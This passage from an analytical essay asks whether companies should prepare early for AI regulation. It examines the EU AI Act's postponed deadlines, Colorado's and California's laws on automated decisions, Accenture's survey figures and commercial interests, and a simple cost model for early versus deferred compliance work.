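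This is a good reply as long as outsiders can check the evidence and binding rules still cover the most dangerous uses. Chakraborty's first step ensures neither, because it produces an internal policy, which Mohanty classifies as the form of self-regulation with no external oversight. The playbook is stricter. After reviewing a voluntary G7 code for AI developers, the World Economic Forum working group concluded that voluntary commitments alone do not make companies transparent and accountable, and recommended adding ways to check their claims, such as standardised reporting. A bank that wants regulators to learn from its bias tests should therefore publish the methods and results, including the tests its tool failed.

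## Does the evidence support preparing early?

A sensible alternative to Chakraborty's advice is to comply with the rules already in force and otherwise wait until lawmakers have settled the duties. A company that waited could build its controls once, to the final text, and avoid paying for documents that are never required. It could also buy compliance tools after other companies had found the faults in them, and it wouldn't have to document AI systems it was going to replace anyway. The drawback is that the deadline may come soon after the final text.

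### How stable the law has been

When President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, most of Accenture's clients lost little, because its reporting duties had never applied to them. Operators of critical infrastructure had more reason to prepare, since the order told officials to work towards making parts of its safety guidelines compulsory. An operator that had adopted NIST's framework for this reason still had a working risk process after the revocation, but was no longer under the same legal pressure to maintain it.

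The EU has changed the AI Act's deadlines more than its requirements. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment's official text, the dates moved because standards and national authorities were late, and keeping the original date could have raised costs significantly.

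Companies that waited were right that the deadline would move, but they took a considerable risk. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and it took effect only six days before the old deadline. If the negotiations had run into August, the high-risk duties would have applied to companies that had not prepared for them.

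The law firm White & Case thinks the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required". That is true for a bank with a CV-screening tool and a credit model, which are both still high-risk. Some manufacturers have less to do. The amendment narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only assists users or improves performance, as long as a failure would not endanger anyone. It also moves machinery out of the Act's main regime and requires the Commission to write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules. A machine maker that has already prepared its files for the AI Act may have to rewrite them, though most of the testing they document should still be useful.

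Another provision favours companies that launch before the duties apply. If a type and model of high-risk system is on the market or in service by then, the company does not have to meet the new requirements for it until the design changes significantly. A bank that starts using its credit model in November 2027 might therefore put off the conformity work for years. But credit models need updating as the economy changes, and a significant redesign would make all the provider's duties apply at once.

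No company in the EU can wait on everything, because much of the Act already applies. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

- **2 February 2025:** the original bans and the duty on AI literacy.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties of companies that make general-purpose models.
- **2 August 2026:** most transparency rules, along with enforcement of the rules above.
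- **2 December 2026:** bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, and the duty to mark synthetic content for certain systems that were on the market before August.

Duties can change even after they take effect. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now they only have to take measures to support it. A company that set every employee an exam in 2025 did more than the law currently requires.

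The best-known US state AI laws matter little to most of Accenture's clients. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 bind large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Colorado's 2024 AI Act is a better test of Chakraborty's advice because it also covered ordinary businesses, such as employers and lenders, that used high-risk AI.

Colorado repealed that law before it took effect. The state had already postponed it to 30 June 2026, as the law firm Baker Botts notes, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers technology that processes personal data to produce outputs such as rankings or scores, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It drops the old law's extensive requirements for risk management and impact assessments,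 as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. Companies must instead tell people when such a tool materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it. That person can ask the company to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human review the decision.

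Suppose a lender spent 2025 writing impact assessments for its Colorado loan model. The state no longer requires them, so a competitor that waited has avoided the whole cost. The lender's inventory of its AI tools is still useful, because the lender still needs to know which of them influence lending decisions.

California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's but cover different systems. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California covers only tools that substantially replace human decision-making. If a recruiter understands a CV tool's ranking, weighs it against other evidence and has the authority to overrule it, the tool would fall outside California's rules. Colorado would probably still cover it, because the ranking affects who gets the job. An inventory entry that records what the tool does and who can overrule it would help with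 both laws. Using the same notice for both would be harder, because California requires the details before the decision and Colorado requires most of them after a bad outcome.

Colorado also shows the risk of waiting for the final text. The attorney general published an interim draft of the detailed rules on 6 October 2026, less than three months before the law starts. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules would appear only shortly before the start date, and asked for at least twelve months to comply. The Chamber is a business lobby and wants lighter duties, but its complaint about the timing is reasonable. A lender that waits for the final rules may have only weeks to write its notices and train its reviewers. The law reduces this risk somewhat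 by giving companies 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be corrected.

Further changes are possible. The AI developer xAI has challenged Colorado's law in court. Before the state enacted the replacement, a federal court limited enforcement of the old law and any successor passed in the same session. The attorney general cannot enforce either one over anything that happens before the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction, or within 14 days after that ruling. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that U.S. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would override state AI laws.

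Despite all these changes, the EU's high-risk list and the new rules in Colorado and California all cover hiring and lending. A company could have predicted which of its systems the rules would cover much more easily than what paperwork they would require. That supports Chakraborty's advice to find and test those systems early, but it is also a reason to delay writing documents for a single law.

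### Whether the readiness gap is real

Chakraborty's main evidence that companies are unprepared comes from Accenture's research. He told HFS Research that 96% of senior executives called the risks of generative AI one of their top priorities, but only 2% of companies had put responsible AI fully into practice.

The two figures measure different things. A bank can treat AI risk as a top priority, test its CV tool and credit model thoroughly, and still be among the 98% because it has not finished with its chatbot. Accenture's *Make responsible AI pervasive and systematic in the enterprise* uses "fully implemented", while Amazon's (2024) announcement of a compliance product uses "fully operationalized". Neither gives the number of companies surveyed or the question they answered, and Chakraborty didn't in the interview either.

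Drawing on more than 1,000 generative AI projects, Chakraborty said organisations already had principles, policies and standards, and were now trying to turn this "paperwork" into action. So the 2% figure does not mean that the other 98% had done nothing.

The meaning of the 2% also changed during the conversation. Chakraborty first described the survey as being about responsible AI, but he agreed when Cushman took the figure to be the share of companies equipped to scale generative AI. The two are the same only if a company can't scale generative AI without complete governance, which is the claim Chakraborty needed to prove.

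Chakraborty told the Accenture podcast that, for the survey he discussed with Cathy Li, the company worked with Stanford University to question more than 1,000 senior executives across 19 industries and 22 countries. Over 77% said their organisations already faced AI regulation or expected to within five years. Over 90% pointed to related obligations from areas such as cybersecurity, consumer protection and data protection.

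These figures reflect expectations about the law and do not measure readiness. The 77% combines companies that already had duties with companies that expected them as late as 2029, so it gives little support for urgent work on any particular rule. The 90% is more useful to Chakraborty because, if a company has to protect customers' data, knowing which AI systems use that data will be valuable whatever happens to AI law.

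In the 2025 playbook, the World Economic Forum gave a still lower figure, writing that less than 1% of organisations had fully put responsible AI into practice "in a comprehensive and anticipatory manner". Readiness may not have halved since 2024, because "anticipatory" may have set a harder test. If 20 companies out of 1,000 had fully implemented responsible AI, but 12 of them managed their present systems well and did little to prepare for future risks, the looser test would give 2% and the stricter one 0.8%, without any company having got worse. To show a decline, Accenture would need to ask comparable companies the same questions in both years and score the answers in the same way.

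Accenture's page also says that 31% of companies expected to finish implementing responsible AI within 18 months. If this comes from the survey Chakraborty quoted in July 2024, they should have finished by about mid-2025. The playbook's figure suggests that most of them missed the target, though part of the shortfall could be due to the playbook using a stricter measure.

The companies that Hacker, Kilian and Costas interviewed also struggled to classify their systems, which suggests that the problem isn't just a consultant's sales pitch. The study is too small to show how many companies are unprepared, however. The EU also gave delays in standards and in setting up national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. If those delays were to blame, some companies were unready because governments were, and starting earlier would not have fixed that.

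None of these figures shows that early governance causes better results. Chakraborty may be right that a lack of governance keeps companies at the pilot stage, but well-managed companies are probably better at both governance and launching products, so the two would occur together even if governance had no effect. Success could also lead to better governance, since a company that earns money from AI can afford more testers. A better study might randomly assign half of a large bank's business units to introduce the new controls, then compare how many AI systems each half launched and how many faults customers found.

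### Accenture's commercial interest

Accenture sells services meant to close the gap that its surveys report. In August 2024, five weeks after the HFS interview, it announced a responsible AI platform with Amazon Web Services. According to Amazon, the platform has five offerings: governance and principles, risk assessment, testing, monitoring and compliance support, and effects on the wider enterprise. These closely match the five steps Chakraborty had recommended in July. The announcement cites the 2% figure and quotes him on the "comprehensive end-to-end services" that Accenture planned to offer.

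Accenture's stake in AI safety work has since grown. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced a business group with Accenture and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. In September 2026, Anthropic also chose Accenture to carry out third-party safety evaluations of its models (Chen, 2026). Each company committed at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading (Reuters, 2026). Accenture's independence as an evaluator is open to question because it has a business built around the same developer's products. That is a separate issue from whether a bank should list its AI systems now, but the deal gives Accenture another reason to want strong demand for AI testing.

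This interest doesn't make Chakraborty's argument wrong. A bank can check for itself whether its inventory is complete, and anyone can look up the dates in the EU AI Act. But it is a good reason to distrust claims that nobody outside Accenture can check, such as the 2% figure, and to look for what the advice leaves out. In the HFS interview, Chakraborty named no work that a company should postpone until the law is settled. Colorado's impact assessments would have been an example, but a consultant paid for compliance work has little reason to volunteer one.

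Others in this debate have interests too. White & Case and Davis Wright Tremaine advise companies on compliance, so they also gain when clients prepare. The Chamber of Commerce represents businesses that would save money from a delay.

### When early work pays

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the best timing depends on the kind of work. Suppose building its controls now would cost a company *C* = €1 million. The rules have a chance *p* = 0.5 of changing, and a change would waste a share *w* = 0.3 of the work. Deferring the work would save *d* = 0.1 of the cost, perhaps because better tools become available, but leaving it late would add *m* = 0.2 of the cost in overtime and expensive consultants. The value of any benefits beyond legal compliance, such as catching a faulty credit model before it loses money, is *b*.

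Building early is the better choice when:

*b* + *mC* > *pwC* + *dC*

The left side is the rush costs the company avoids plus the other benefits, *b*. The right side is the expected waste plus the savings the company gives up by not deferring. With these numbers, the company avoids €200,000 in rush costs, expects to waste €150,000 and gives up €100,000 in savings. Building early is therefore better if *b* is more than €50,000, or 5% of the cost.

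The result depends heavily on *w*. A change in the rules might waste only 5% of the value of an inventory, but half the value of files written to one law's requirements. The table assumes €1 million of each kind of work so that they can be compared.

| Kind of work | Share wasted if rules change (*w*) | Expected waste | Other benefits needed (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 0.05 | €25,000 | None; early work is already €75,000 ahead |
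| Mixed programme | 0.3 | €150,000 | More than €50,000 |
| Law-specific files | 0.5 | €250,000 | More than €150,000 |

On these numbers, the inventory is worth building early even if the rules are certain to change. The files are worth writing early only if the chance of the rules changing is below 20%, or if the files bring substantial other benefits.

A company can also do some of the work early and the rest later. Suppose its €1 million programme consists of €200,000 for the inventory and €800,000 for files, with no other benefits. Compared with doing everything late, doing everything early costs €105,000 more, while building only the inventory early saves €15,000.

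The calculation slightly favors early preparation because it assumes that a company that waits will have to rush. The final text of the EU's amendment appeared more than 16 months before the hiring and credit duties apply, which leaves time for orderly work. If *m* falls to 0.05, starting even the inventory early is justified only if it brings at least €75,000 in other benefits. In Colorado, where the detailed rules come so late, *m* could be much higher. At 0.4, early work on the files would have a net benefit of €50,000. But if lawmakers drop a duty altogether, as Colorado did with impact assessments, all the early work on it is wasted, and companies that waited don't have to rush.

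A company in the EU needs an inventory now to check whether any of its systems fall under the bans or the transparency rules, and White & Case recommends reviewing inventories against the newest bans. The CV tool and the credit model are also worth testing now, since both already affect people's jobs and loans. The bank can wait for the EU's technical standards before starting the credit model's formal conformity file, as long as it sets a date in 2027 when it will start even if the standards aren't ready.
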